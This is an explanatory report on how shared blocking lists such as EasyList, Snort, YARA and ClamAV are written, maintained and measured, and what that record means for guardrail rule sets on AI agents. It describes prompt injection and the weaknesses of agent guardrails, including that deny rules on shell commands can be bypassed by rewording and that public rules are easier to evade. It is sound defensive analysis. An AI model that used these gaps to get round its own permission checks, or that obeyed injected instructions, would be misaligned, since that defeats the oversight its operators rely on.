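# What community-maintained filter and signature lists teach about shared guardrails for AI agents

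## How shared blocking rules work, from web ads to AI agents

A shared deny rule is a written pattern with an action attached. When something matches the pattern, a program blocks or flags it. One person or group writes the rule, and many independent parties run it. Ad blockers, network sensors and antivirus programs have worked this way for decades. People who work on ad blocking call a rule a filter, and antivirus companies call it a signature. A rule set is a maintained, versioned collection of rules, known in ad blocking as a list. The maintainer is whoever decides which rules enter, change or leave the set. A consumer is a product or organisation that runs a rule set without maintaining it.

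Since 2026, developers have published similar rule sets for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools such as a shell (a program that runs text commands), a browser or an email account. Agents can use these tools to delete files or send mail, so developers add checks outside the model, called guardrails, that can stop or flag an agent's input, output or tool use. Many guardrails match patterns, much as an ad blocker does. How much the older lists' record applies to the new ones depends partly on how similar the rules are, which is easiest to judge by reading a few.

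### Four kinds of rule, part by part

EasyList, a widely used ad-blocking list, is a plain text file with one filter to a line. The browser extension Adblock Plus runs it by default, and Adblock Plus' *How to write filters* documents the syntax with harmless examples like this one:

```
||example.com/tracker^$~image
```

The two bars anchor the pattern to the start of a domain name, so one filter covers the address with `http`, `https` or `www` in front. The literal text to match comes next. The caret matches a single separator, such as a slash or a question mark, or the end of the address, so the filter matches `/tracker?id=5` but not `/trackers`. The dollar sign opens the options, and `~image` applies the filter to every type of request except images. A line in this form always blocks, so no part of it names the action.

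An exception rule allows something that another rule would block, and EasyList's syntax marks it with `@@`. In Adblock Plus, for example, a user who writes the filter `adv` to catch adverts also blocks `http://example.com/advice.html`, a legitimate page whose address contains the same three letters. The user can narrow the filter or add `@@advice`, which overrides any filter that matches the same request.

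Rick Petnel started EasyList in spring 2005 to make filters that people could easily understand and edit. By January 2009 it had about four million users. Petnel died that April, and Ares2, who wrote the German list, took over. Other volunteers followed, most of them known only by screen names. EasyList merged with another list, Fanboy's List, in May 2013, and according to EasyList's own history, Fanboy has been the main author since then. Its repository now lists four maintainers: Fanboy, MonztA, Khrin and Yuki2718. Adblock Plus and uBlock Origin, another content blocker, both load EasyList by default. A comment at the top of the file, such as `! Expires: 5 days`, sets how often the extension downloads a fresh copy.

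Snort inspects network traffic. Martin Roesch's copyright in it dates from 1998, according to The Snort Project's *SNORT Users Manual*, the company Sourcefire's from 2003 and Cisco's from 2014. Cisco's *Understand Snort3 Rules* sets a toy task, finding the word "malicious" in a web address. A rule for it, adapted from Cisco's answer, can read:

```
alert http ( msg:"Suspicious word in web address";
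    flow:to_server,established; http_uri;
    content:"malicious", depth 20; sid:1000001; )
```

The part before the parenthesis is the header, which gives the action (`alert`) and the type of traffic (`http`). In the body, `msg` is the text Snort prints with each event. `flow` restricts the rule to traffic going to a server over an established connection, `http_uri` limits the search to the web address, and `content` gives the word, which must appear within the first 20 characters. `sid` is the rule's number. Numbers above 1,000,000 are for rules that a site writes for itself. *SID Private Number range?* (Poppi, 2002) quotes this convention from the manual of the day.

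With `alert`, Snort only records an event. If the rule began with `drop`, Snort would discard the packet, and with `block` it would also block the rest of the session. Cisco's *Intrusion Rule Header Action* explains that a rule beginning with `pass` overrides alert rules by default, so it serves as Snort's exception rule. The toy rule would benefit from such an exception because it would also match a dictionary's page at `/define/malicious`.

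Talos, Cisco's threat research group, publishes the main Snort rule sets. Paying subscribers receive new rules immediately and registered users receive them 30 days later, according to a 2022 message on the Snort mailing list. This division goes back to a contested change of licence. A community set is free to everyone. Esler (2019), who managed the communities division at Talos, said in *Using both Snort registered rules and community rules* that Talos updated this set daily.

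YARA rules describe files. Victor Alvarez of VirusTotal, a service that runs suspicious files through many antivirus engines, wrote the tool to help malware researchers identify and classify samples. A rule, as YARA's documentation defines it, is a set of strings with a true-or-false expression that supplies the logic. A harmless one looks like this:

```
rule HarmlessGreeting
{
    strings:
        $greeting = "hello, world"
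        $marker = { 0A 1B 2C 3D 4E 5F }
    condition:
        $greeting or $marker
}
```

The `strings` part names two patterns, one a piece of text and the other six bytes in hexadecimal (base-16) notation. The `condition` makes a file match if it contains either. Longer rules usually open with a `meta` block for the author, date and description. Stairwell's *Writing Your First YARA Rule* points out that this block doesn't affect matching. YARA reports the name of the rule that matched, and the surrounding program handles any action. VirusTotal is now building a successor, YARA-X, and VirusTotal's *Getting started* uses the same rule format. YARA has no central list comparable to EasyList. Companies, researchers and volunteers each publish their own collections, and users fetch them however each publisher allows.

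Antivirus signatures go back to the 1980s. ClamAV, an open-source antivirus engine, dates from 2002, and Talos maintains its signatures. The simplest kind, which ClamAV's *File hash signatures* demonstrates on a file called `test.exe`, has three fields:

```
48c4533230e1ae1c118c741c0db19dfb:17387:test.exe
```

The long string is a hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from the whole file. The file's size in bytes and a name for the detection follow. Such a signature almost never catches the wrong file, but it stops matching as soon as a single byte changes. A pattern signature is more tolerant. ClamAV's older manual lays one out as a name, a file type, a position and a run of bytes, and ClamAV's *Body-based Signature Content Format* converts a harmless sentence into the bytes. Together they give:

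```
Example.Sentence:0:*:486f7720646f2049206c6f6f6b20696e206865783f0a
```

Here `0` means any type of file, `*` means any position, and the digits encode "How do I look in hex?" followed by a line break. The signature still matches if other parts of the file change, but it would also match a harmless file that quotes the sentence.

ClamAV's updater, FreshClam, compares the latest version numbers with those of the files on disk and downloads only the differences. In an example from ClamAV (2021), the instructions for removing 10,000 signatures were about 60 KB. FreshClam checks the digital signature on each download to guard against tampering, and by default it test-loads the new set before replacing the old one.

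### One tool call, from request to decision

A tool call is one request by an agent to use a tool, together with its arguments. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks each call against written rules, and its documentation describes the order of events in detail. Suppose a developer has written two rules for `git`, the program that records versions of source code:

```
allow: Bash(git commit *)
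deny:  Bash(git push *)
```

`Bash` is the shell tool, and the asterisk matches any text. The agent may save changes on the developer's machine (`commit`) but may not send them to a shared server (`push`). It now asks to run `git commit -m "Fix typo" && git push origin main`, which is two commands in one line.

Claude Code checks the call before anything runs. In the sequence that Anthropic documents for developers who build on Claude Code, hooks come first. A hook is a script the developer writes. It can refuse the call, but Claude Code still checks a call the hook approves against the deny and ask rules. The deny rules come next. Claude Code splits the line into its two commands, finds that the second matches `Bash(git push *)`, and refuses the whole call.

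If the agent had asked only for the commit, no deny rule would have blocked the call. No ask rule matches it either; those rules send a call to a person or to the developer's code for confirmation. The permission mode, which applies to the whole session, may then decide the outcome, and one mode sends calls to a separate classifier model. In the default mode, the commit goes on to the allow rules, matches `Bash(git commit *)` and runs without a prompt. If nothing had matched, a function supplied by the developer would have decided whether to allow the call.

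Claude Code, not the model, enforces these rules. Instructions in a prompt can influence what the agent attempts, but Anthropic stresses that they do not change what Claude Code permits. Developers can share the rules across an organisation by keeping them in version control.

Deny rules also override allow rules, however specific the allow rule is. EasyList works the other way, since an ad-blocking list can contain a broad filter and correct its mistakes with exceptions. A Claude Code user who adopts someone else's deny rule for shell commands and finds it too broad can't fix it with an allow rule and has to edit or remove the deny rule. (Rules about file paths do permit exceptions, but only to deny rules from the same source, such as one settings file.) The obvious argument for this design is safety, since a careless allow rule can't override a deny rule. The drawback is that a rule's author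 has to get its scope right for everyone who uses it.

Other agent toolkits resolve conflicts between rules differently. OpenAI's Codex applies the strictest decision among all the rules that match. Docker's toolkit checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules. Given an allow rule for every `git` command and an ask rule for `git push`, Claude Code and Codex would normally stop for confirmation before a push, while Docker's toolkit would run it without asking. A shared rule can therefore behave differently across products even after it has been translated into each one's syntax.

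All of these checks compare text, but differently written commands can run the same program, so Anthropic warns that a deny rule on a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Where a restriction has to hold, the company recommends a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a process can reach, however the command is written.

### Text, tool calls and skills

Some rules for agents inspect text that the agent is about to read, and others inspect its tool calls. The first kind mainly targets prompt injection, which is instructions that someone hides in a web page, email or document to redirect the agent. Google's *Agent Threat Rules (ATR) guardrail plugin for ADK*, which documents one open rule set for agents, has separate checks for the user's message, the full prompt that goes to the model and the arguments of each tool call.

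Patterns are harder to write for text than for tool calls. People can phrase the same instruction in many ways, and a harmless article about prompt injection may quote the words a rule matches. A tool call names a tool and supplies arguments in known fields, so a rule can target specific fields. However, the call comes after the model has already read whatever misled it.

The remaining kind of rule works before the agent starts. A skill is an installable package of instructions and code that extends an agent, and a scanner is a program that inspects a file or skill and gives a verdict using rules, a model or both. Cisco AI Defense's *Skill Scanner* checks every file in a skill against YARA and other patterns. It can also analyze how data moves through the code and use a language model to review the instructions. Slower methods are practical at this stage because nobody is waiting for a command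 to finish. Cisco AI Defense cautions that a scan without findings does not show that a skill is safe.

### The life of a rule

A rule usually begins with a report. ClamAV users submit malicious files that the engine missed, and the ClamAV team reviews each one. EasyList takes complaints in a forum, by email and on GitHub, where anyone can also propose a change to the list. The project puts these contact details at the top of the lists it distributes, including *Anti AI Suggestions*, a 2026 list that hides AI-generated summaries on web pages.

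The main choice in drafting a rule is how broad to make it. A shorter pattern catches more variants of the target but also more harmless content. Open Skill Index's *yara-rule-authoring* recommends writing each YARA rule for one malware family, because a rule for "ransomware" in general "catches everything and nothing". Much drafting is now automated. ClamAV reported in 2021 that Talos had invested heavily in automating the creation and testing of signatures.

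Careful maintainers test a rule on both harmful and harmless material before releasing it. The same YARA guidance calls for testing against known-clean files. ClamAV tests each update for false alarms and confirms that the last two stable release series of the engine can load it. OpenAI's Codex lets authors include examples in a rule of commands that must match and commands that must not, and it checks them whenever it loads the rules. Such tests cover only the cases the author thought of.

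ClamAV then releases updates once or twice a day. New signatures go into a daily file, and those that have shown a low risk of false alarms later move to the main file. When a rule turns out to be wrong, its maintainer can narrow it, delete it or add an exception. In Suricata, an intrusion detection system closely related to Snort, rules have a revision number next to their identifier, as the sample in Suricata's *Meta Keywords* shows. Users can then tell which version of a rule they have.

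A correction helps users only once it reaches them. The list against AI summaries has an update interval of nine days, so a browser could keep a mistake for about nine days after the maintainers fix it. Snort's registered users get rules 30 days late, and presumably corrections too.

Retiring old rules is the stage that maintainers can most easily neglect. A stale rule, one whose target has gone or changed, takes up memory and download time even if it never matches anything again. ClamAV (2025) acknowledged that its signature set had grown without bound since 2002, and announced that Talos would start retiring old signatures on 16 December 2025. Talos judges each signature by how often it has matched anything in data from Talos and its partners over an extended period, and promises to restore a retired signature if the threat comes back. The first round was to shrink the main file from 163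 MB to about 80 MB.

### Two kinds of error

A false positive is something harmless that a rule blocks or flags, like the advice page, and a false negative is something harmful that no rule catches. Four counts are enough to measure both: true positives (TP, harmful and blocked or flagged), false positives (FP), false negatives (FN) and true negatives (TN, harmless and left alone).

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the rules catch, TP / (TP + FN).
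- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful, TP / (TP + FP).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the rules block or flag, FP / (FP + TN).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls, 20 of them harmful, and a rule set flags 25 calls, 15 of them correctly. Recall is 15/20, or 75%, and precision is 15/25, or 60%. The ten false alarms are 40% of the 25 flagged calls but only about 1% of the 980 harmless calls, which is the false-positive rate. A claim about accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure it uses.

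All three measures also depend on agreement about what counts as harm. EasyList does not directly target a site's promotion of itself, so missing a banner for the site's own newsletter is not a false negative by the list's standard, even if readers find it annoying. Agreement is harder to reach for agents, because a command such as `git push` can be routine at one company and forbidden at another. An allowlist, which permits only what it lists, avoids the need to describe every harm, but someone still has to decide what belongs on it.

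The evidence on shared rules covers five topics. Curation is the work of choosing, writing and testing rules, and much depends on who does it and how many people it takes. For false positives, the harm they do matters as much as how often they occur, and it often falls on someone other than the maintainer who made the mistake. Adversarial adaptation is how attackers and advertisers respond to rules, which they can read as easily as anyone else when the rule set is public. Governance covers who has the authority to list something, on what terms consumers get the rules, and how a party can appeal a listing. Staleness concerns how quickly rules outlive their targets and whether anyone removes them.

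## What logic and arithmetic say about lists of known bad things

Several arguments about deny rules don't need data on any particular list. If they are right, they apply however careful the maintainer is, so they help show how much good curation can achieve.

### Refusing by default

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight influential design principles. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965, is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, because mistakes are then easier to notice. If an allowlist omits something legitimate, the system refuses an entitled user, who soon complains. If a deny list omits something harmful, the system lets it through, and in normal use nobody may notice. Allowlists may contain just as many mistakes, but people find them sooner and suffer less from them in the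 meantime. The argument is weaker for ad blocking, where a reader can see a missed advert and report it, than for an agent that quietly sends a file to the wrong person.

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, criticised the practice of listing every known threat, which he called "enumerating badness". A typical antivirus package at the time recognised more than 75,000 viruses, and industry analysts counted between 200 and 700 new threats a month. Ranum had about 30 legitimate programs on his own computer, and he argued that it would be far easier to list those and let nothing else run. He had persuaded a client who owned a banking website to do something similar with web requests. The client had wanted to divert known attacks, but Ranum had the site list every correctly formed address and divert all other requests to a locked-down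 server. He reports that the site held up well, but gives no figures.

Ranum's comparison is uneven because the 75,000 viruses threatened everyone, while the 30 programs were just the ones he used. Other users would have a different 30, and an allowlist that suited every customer of an antivirus company would have to include all of their programs. Threats vary much less between customers, so a company can list them once and sell the list to everybody. Ranum himself noted, with some scorn, that people pay $29.95 a year to avoid writing down what they use.

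He also expected executives to object that their networks were too complicated for anyone to list every program. He answered that a chief technology officer who has no idea what the technology is doing hardly deserves the title. Miessler, in *Markus Ranum an idealist to a fault*, replied that most administrators look after systems that other people wrote, and barely have the power to ask for patches. Schneier, in *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting* (2011), thought that allowlists suited machines with a narrow use, such as those in hotel lobbies, but that programs on general-purpose computers were too varied for them. He also gave the iPhone as an example of an allowlist that millions of people share. It works because Apple approves every program, which leaves users with less choice.

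Resolving the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone can list the legitimate uses beforehand. Someone probably can for an agent that copies invoices into a ledger. But a coding agent composes new commands for every task, so a developer who allows only `git commit` will have to approve or refuse nearly everything else. The answer can also differ within one agent, which may need only five network addresses but an unpredictable range of shell commands.

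A short allowlist may also permit more than it seems to. Virus Bulletin's *The dark side of whitelisting* (2007) pointed out that one program's data is another program's code. A list of approved programs does not block a malicious macro inside a document, because the word processor that runs the macro is on the list. Similarly, an agent with permission to run the Python interpreter can do whatever Python code can do on that machine.

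Refusal isn't always safe either. Massacci, in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, argues that Saltzer and Schroeder tacitly assumed a system whose purpose is to use information, where someone who fails to get a file is no worse off than before. Massacci contrasts this with the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors misled the anti-stall software, the pilots failed to override it, and the aircraft dived. Agents act on things as well as read them. If a guardrail lets an agent stop a server and then blocks the command to restart it, the result is worse than if the agent had done nothing. This objection applies to both deny rules and allowlists, since both work by refusing.

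### Cohen's proof that no virus detector is perfect

Someone who does choose to list threats might hope for a list, or at least a program, that never makes a mistake. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, proved that for viruses no such program can exist. He defined a virus by its ability to infect, which means inserting a copy of itself, possibly an altered one, into other programs. The proof is by contradiction:

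1. Suppose there is a detector, D, that examines any program and always determines correctly whether it is a virus.
2. Someone could then write a program, C, that runs D on C's own code. If D's verdict is "virus", C infects nothing. If the verdict is "not a virus", C infects another program.
3. A verdict of "virus" is wrong, because C then infects nothing. A verdict of "not a virus" is also wrong, because C then infects something.
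4. D therefore misjudges C, which contradicts the assumption that D is always correct. No such detector exists.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), reaches the same conclusion from Alan Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever finish running. Evans takes any program, confines it so that it can't alter real files, and adds an infection step at the end. The combined program is a virus only if the original program finishes, so a perfect virus detector would also solve Turing's problem. Rice's theorem extends Turing's result to any non-trivial question about what a program does, so no scanner can determine without error, for every possible skill, whether the skill's code will ever send a password to a stranger.

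However, the proof establishes only that every detector misjudges at least one program, not how many it misjudges or whether anyone will ever encounter one. Evans notes that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. It could avoid false positives by flagging nothing, or false negatives by flagging everything, but it can't avoid both. Cohen wrote that a suitable scheme can detect any particular virus, and that a defender might accept errors of both kinds to catch many viruses. *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result* (Bergstra and Ponse, 2004) instead proposes a form of risk assessment that a program can carry out correctly for a large class of program behaviours.

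The proof also matters more for some guardrails than for others. A scanner that inspects a skill before installation has to predict what code will do, which is the kind of problem Cohen and Evans describe. A rule that compares a tool call with a fixed pattern, such as `git push`, doesn't have to predict anything. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a monitor that watches a program's actions and interrupts harmful ones couldn't be perfect, though someone would first have to define "harmful" precisely. If a tool call starts an unfamiliar program, judging the call again requires prediction, because its text shows little about what the program will do.

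Another of Cohen's observations probably matters more for shared lists than the proof does. Although any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, an attacker can write a virus that gets past any particular scheme, and knowing how the scheme works makes this easier. Saltzer and Schroeder held that a protection mechanism should not depend on attackers' ignorance of its design. Deny rules fit this principle badly because they work best against people who haven't read them.

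Cohen concluded that defenders do better with a variety of defences, because a single virus might defeat all the defences if they were identical. Saltzer and Schroeder likewise advised designers to minimise mechanisms that many users depend on, partly because such a mechanism has to satisfy all of them. A widely shared rule set is one of these mechanisms. Everyone who uses it inherits its gaps and bad rules but also receives the corrections. We can't tell from logic alone which effect is larger.

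### The base rate

A detector can be accurate by ordinary standards and still produce mostly false alarms. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates this with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. The disease affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 have it and 99 of those test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to guess much higher because they overlook the disease's base rate, meaning how common it is.

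Bayes' theorem gives the general relationship. In the terms used for rule sets, with *b* for the share of all items that are harmful, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate, it is:

```
precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)
```

The first term in the denominator is the share of all items that the rules flag correctly, and the second is the share they flag wrongly. When *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is almost 1, so the second term is close to *f* and can exceed the first even when *f* is small.

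Axelsson applied this to a small computer network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. With a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 58% of alarms would be genuine. Perfect recall would raise this to about 66%. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there would be about 100 false alarms a day and 2% of alarms would be genuine. Axelsson believed that an operator would soon ignore such a system, based on studies of power stations, paper mills and similar plants, since nobody had run the experiment for intrusion detection.

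The same calculation works for agents. Suppose, for illustration, that agents make 100,000 tool calls, 10 of them harmful, and that a rule set catches 70% of the harmful ones. The Agent Threat Rules project reports false-positive rates of 9% for its broad setting and 0.24% for its strict setting. If the rules catch 7 harmful calls at either setting, they also raise about 9,000 false alarms at the broad setting and about 240 at the strict one. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.007%.

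The table repeats the calculation with more harmful calls.

| Harmful calls in 100,000 | Caught at 70% recall | False alarms at 9% | Precision at 9% | False alarms at 0.24% | Precision at 0.24% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 8,999 | 0.08% | 240 | 2.8% |
| 100 | 70 | 8,991 | 0.8% | 240 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 8,910 | 7.3% | 238 | 75% |

The comparison makes the strict setting look better than it is, because it assumes the same recall for both settings. A strict setting that runs only some of the rules can't catch more than the full set does, and will usually catch less.

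Low precision causes different problems depending on what a rule does. If the rule only raises an alarm, a person has to review 9,000 alarms to find 7 harmful calls. If it blocks calls, nobody has to review anything, but agents lose 9% of their harmless calls, almost regardless of how rare attacks are. A blocking rule with poor precision that rarely fires may be more tolerable than a more precise one that interrupts work every few minutes.

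There are ways to reduce the problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies of waiting before responding, since acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A guardrail can also use rules as a first filter and send whatever they flag to a slower check. If the second check wrongly upheld 1% of the 9,000 false alarms, 90 would remain. The second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first, and it can't catch the three harmful calls that no rule flagged.

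Signatures did better in the published tests Axelsson reviewed than his arithmetic might suggest. In an evaluation for DARPA, the US defence research agency, the best signature-based detector came close to the performance he required. Some statistical detectors, which learn what is normal and flag departures from it, had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. This is some evidence against Ranum's proposal to list good things, since learning what is normal is an automated way of doing that. But the evidence was thin. The DARPA evaluation used simulated traffic, Axelsson couldn't obtain the data because of export restrictions, and the detectors were much worse at catching attacks that were new to them.

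Rarity has the same effect in recent tests on agents. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports on a detector with an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it ranks a random attack above a random harmless case about 88% of the time. When attacks were 2% of cases and the threshold was meant to catch 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If attacks were 0.1% of cases, the formula predicts that 0.4% of its alerts would be true.

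### How errors add up as a list grows

A maintainer who tests each new rule separately may find that every one has a negligible false-positive rate, and still end up with a rule set that errs often. Suppose that each rule wrongly flags a harmless item with probability *p*. It leaves the item alone with probability 1 − *p*. If there are *n* rules and their errors are independent, all of them leave the item alone with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one flags it is therefore:

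```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If each rule wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless items, a set of 652 rules, the size of one published set for agents, flags about 6.3% of them. A set ten times as large would flag about 48%. To keep the total at 0.24% with 652 rules, each rule would have to err only about once in 270,000 harmless items.

Some rules may come close to that standard. CloneGuard, a small open-source guardrail for coding agents, reports that one of its rules had a false-positive rate of 0.0024% over 208,127 coding sessions, or about five sessions. If 652 independent rules all did as well, together they would wrongly flag about 1.6% of sessions. Assuming that they would is risky, because the figure covers only one rule, which its own developers chose to report.

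Real rules are not independent. Several may flag the same article about prompt injection because it quotes the phrases they match. When rules err on the same items, the total error rate is lower than the formula gives. If all 652 rules err on the same items, the set flags only 0.01% of harmless material. If no two rules err on the same item, the rates add up to 6.52%. The independent case is close to this upper limit because two rare errors seldom coincide by chance. If the 652 rules are really about 65 independent groups of near-duplicates, and the rules in each group err on the same items, the total is about 0.65%.

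Overlap also limits the benefits of a growing list. A new rule raises recall only if it catches something the existing rules miss, and a near-duplicate does little good or harm. The worst additions catch nothing new but add false positives. A rule can become one of these by going stale, because it can still match harmless material. Retiring old rules, as ClamAV has begun to do, can therefore improve accuracy as well as save memory.

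The formula also treats all rules as equally good, but a single bad one can ruin the set. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied rules from Falco, a tool that watches for suspicious activity on servers, to sessions of AI agents. Every session set off at least one rule, so both recall and the false-positive rate were 100%. A rule about reading sensitive files fired in every session, and a rule about starting a shell fired in 99.3% of harmless sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones. These rules are meant for servers where such events are unusual, but agents start shells all the time. Counting how many rules fired in each session separated malicious from harmless sessions only slightly better than chance.

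Errors also accumulate over the length of a task. If a rule set wrongly flags 0.24% of harmless calls and the errors are independent, a task of 50 calls has about an 11% chance of at least one false alarm. If it wrongly flags 9%, the chance is about 99%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-tests prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of agents' tools, reports both the rate for single outputs and the share of tasks with at least one flagged output. Errors can overlap here too, because a command that sets off a rule once will probably do so each time the agent repeats it.

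### What only measurement can settle

The formulas are sound, but their results depend on the accuracy of their inputs. Axelsson called his own probabilities subjective and asked for measurements to replace them. The share of harmful calls is especially important: in the table, the strict setting is nearly useless with 10 harmful calls in 100,000 and fairly good with 1,000. No argument can establish which figure is closer to the true one for a particular company, and the share can change whenever attackers decide to target that company.

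A rule's false-positive rate also depends on the harmless material it checks. More than five years ago, the security company Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious commands with an unusual text format. AI agents now write harmless commands in a similar format and trigger the rule, so Sophos had to tighten it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, found a comparable effect in prompt-injection detectors. One detector scored above 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, on material like its training data. But it wrongly flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects from public sources. Shire and Kim chose those prompts to be difficult, so a third is not an estimate of what users would see. Still, a published rate is hard to apply without knowing what the testers counted as ordinary material.

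Recall has the same problem, since a test against old attacks may be a poor guide to how well the rules catch attackers who have read them. A formula also can't show whether a rule has the information it needs, because a harmful action and a harmless one can look identical in the fields it inspects. The overlap between rules can't be known in advance either, so someone has to run the complete set on the same harmless material and count the items it flags, instead of adding up each rule's separate score.

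Even then, the counts give a refused `git commit` the same weight as a server that an agent can't restart.

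## EasyList's revision history and web crawls: how a volunteer list grows, errs and ages

EasyList is unusually easy to study because its maintainers keep the old versions in a public repository and its users report mistakes in a public forum. Researchers can see when each rule was added and removed, and can run the list against real web pages to count the matches. *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) examines how the list grows and how much of it is in use. Two of the three researchers worked for Brave, whose browser has a built-in ad blocker. *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks* (Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) examines the list's mistakes and how advertisers try to get around it.

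### Growth, and two ways of counting it

Snyder and colleagues compared EasyList at the end of each day with the previous day's version over nine years. They counted 124,615 rules added and 52,146 removed, or about 2.4 additions for every removal. The list grew steadily except for a jump in 2013 from its merger with Fanboy's List. By February 2019 it had 71,217 rules. Of these, 33,703 blocked requests to addresses, 31,389 hid parts of a page, and 6,125 were exceptions.

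More than 6,000 people had registered on the forum, but very few decided what went into the list. The five most active contributors made 77% of the 93,858 changes. Changes were frequent, with half of the gaps between them shorter than 70 minutes.

Alrizah and colleagues cover nearly the same period, from November 2009 to December 2018, but count far more changes: 534,020 additions and 448,479 removals by 27 editors. Their totals are larger mainly because they compared successive versions of the list instead of successive days. They kept 55,607 versions, after discarding those that only removed duplicates or rearranged the list. Suppose that in one day an editor adds a rule, finds that it breaks a shop's checkout page, replaces it with a narrower one, and then rewrites that. Counting by version gives three additions and two removals, while counting by day gives one addition. Some rules also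 entered and left the list several times over the years. Snyder and colleagues counted by day because comparing individual changes had exaggerated the number of rules that changed.

The two counts show roughly similar net growth, at 72,469 and 85,541 rules. They differ more on how much revision that growth took, and the larger count of revisions is probably the better guide to the workload for anyone planning a similar rule set. It implies about eleven additions or removals for each rule of net growth.

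Snyder and colleagues also found that half of the rules maintainers removed had been in the list for more than 3.8 years. This figure excludes rules still in the list and rules added and removed within a day. It presumably also counts an edited rule as one removal and one addition, so it doesn't measure how long a typical rule stays useful.

Growth has since slowed. *Understanding Regional Filter Lists* (Böttger, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that EasyList had 74,564 rules in May 2024, only about 3,300 more than in February 2019. The list had previously grown by about 8,000 rules a year. The studies count rules slightly differently (Alrizah and colleagues had already found more than 73,000 in December 2018), but that difference is too small to explain the slowdown. Editors were still changing the list constantly, so they must have removed almost as many rules as they added.

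### Most rules never match anything

To find out how many of EasyList's rules are used, Snyder and colleagues visited 10,000 websites every day for 74 days, from 24 July to 5 October 2018. Half were the 5,000 most popular sites as ranked by Alexa, a web traffic company, and the rest were a random sample from the remainder of its top million. On each site, a program opened the home page and up to three pages linked from it, and recorded every request the pages made. The program blocked nothing, and the researchers worked out afterwards which requests an up-to-date EasyList would have blocked. They left out the rules that hide parts of a page, because these do little for privacy and their effect varies with what the reader does on the page.

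Only 4,038 of the blocking and exception rules, or 9.84%, matched anything in the 74 days. On an average day, 5.14% did. Among the rules that matched, a few accounted for most of the matches, and only 1.83% of all rules matched more than 1,000 times. One rule from September 2010, which blocks images and some other content from addresses containing `.com/ads/`, matched 748,330 times.

Maintainers added 2,202 rules during the study, about 30 a day. Of these, 208 (9.45%) matched at least once, close to the share for older rules. But the new rules that matched did so only 0.65 times a day on average, compared with 6.14 times for the older ones. Snyder and colleagues suggest that the list already blocked the most troublesome content, leaving less for new rules to match.

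Other crawls gave similar results. Brave's *The Mounting Cost of Stale Ad Blocking Rules* describes an earlier crawl by the same team, in July 2018, in which about 8% of 39,198 rules matched something and 201 rules did 90% of the blocking. Böttger and colleagues later tested EasyList and eight regional lists by visiting 1.8 million pages from servers in nine countries, and 6.6% of the 122,548 rules matched at least one request. The 100 most frequently matched rules accounted for 80% of the requests the lists identified, and the top 1,000 for 99%.

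Brave plausibly suggests that idle rules pile up because the benefit of adding a rule is easier to measure than the harm of removing one. An editor can watch an advert disappear after adding a rule, but can't see all the sites where adverts might come back after deleting one.

### Why an idle rule may still be worth keeping

A rule that matches nothing in a crawl may be useless, or it may be meant for something the crawler never saw. The 5,000 less popular sites came from a pool of about 995,000, so the crawler had only about a 1 in 200 chance of visiting any particular site in that pool. Rules written for just one of these sites are probably common, since users had reported missed adverts on more than 12,000 different sites.

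The crawler also covered less of each site than a person would. It didn't log in, went only one link deep from the home page, and used Amazon cloud addresses, which some sites treat as a sign of an automated visitor. The share of rules that matched nearly doubled from one day of crawling to the full 74, so a longer crawl would probably have matched more of them.

How often a rule matches is a poor measure of its value. Snyder and colleagues counted every match equally, but they acknowledge that a rule which rarely matches might stop something much worse than an advert. This probably matters more for AI agents, where a rule against deleting a company's main database might match once in several years and still be the most valuable one in the set. A rule can also stop matching because it worked. An ad network might abandon an address after EasyList lists it, but could return to it if the maintainers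 deleted the rule.

A maintainer who deletes rules just because they look unused can end up blocking more harmless content, since some of those rules may be exceptions that let requests through. Snyder and colleagues ran Adblock Plus with only the rules that had matched in their crawl and compared it with the full list. The number of requests that an exception let through fell from 11,905 to 2,508. The number of blocked requests rose slightly, from 30,149 to 30,611, even though the list was less than a tenth as long. The researchers attribute the rise to the missing exceptions.

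ClamAV's test for retiring signatures is probably a better guide than a crawl because it reflects what people encounter, but it has the same difficulty with rare but serious threats.

### Checking the busy rules first

Snyder and colleagues proposed keeping the idle rules but checking them later. Ad blockers normally hold up each request until they have compared it with the whole list. The proposed version works in three steps:

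1. Before a request leaves the browser, the blocker compares it with a short list of 3,259 busy rules. If one of them applies, it blocks the request.
2. Otherwise the request goes ahead, and the blocker compares it with the other 35,873 rules in the background.
3. If one of those rules matches, it is too late to stop this request. The blocker moves the rule to the short list, so that it can stop the next one.

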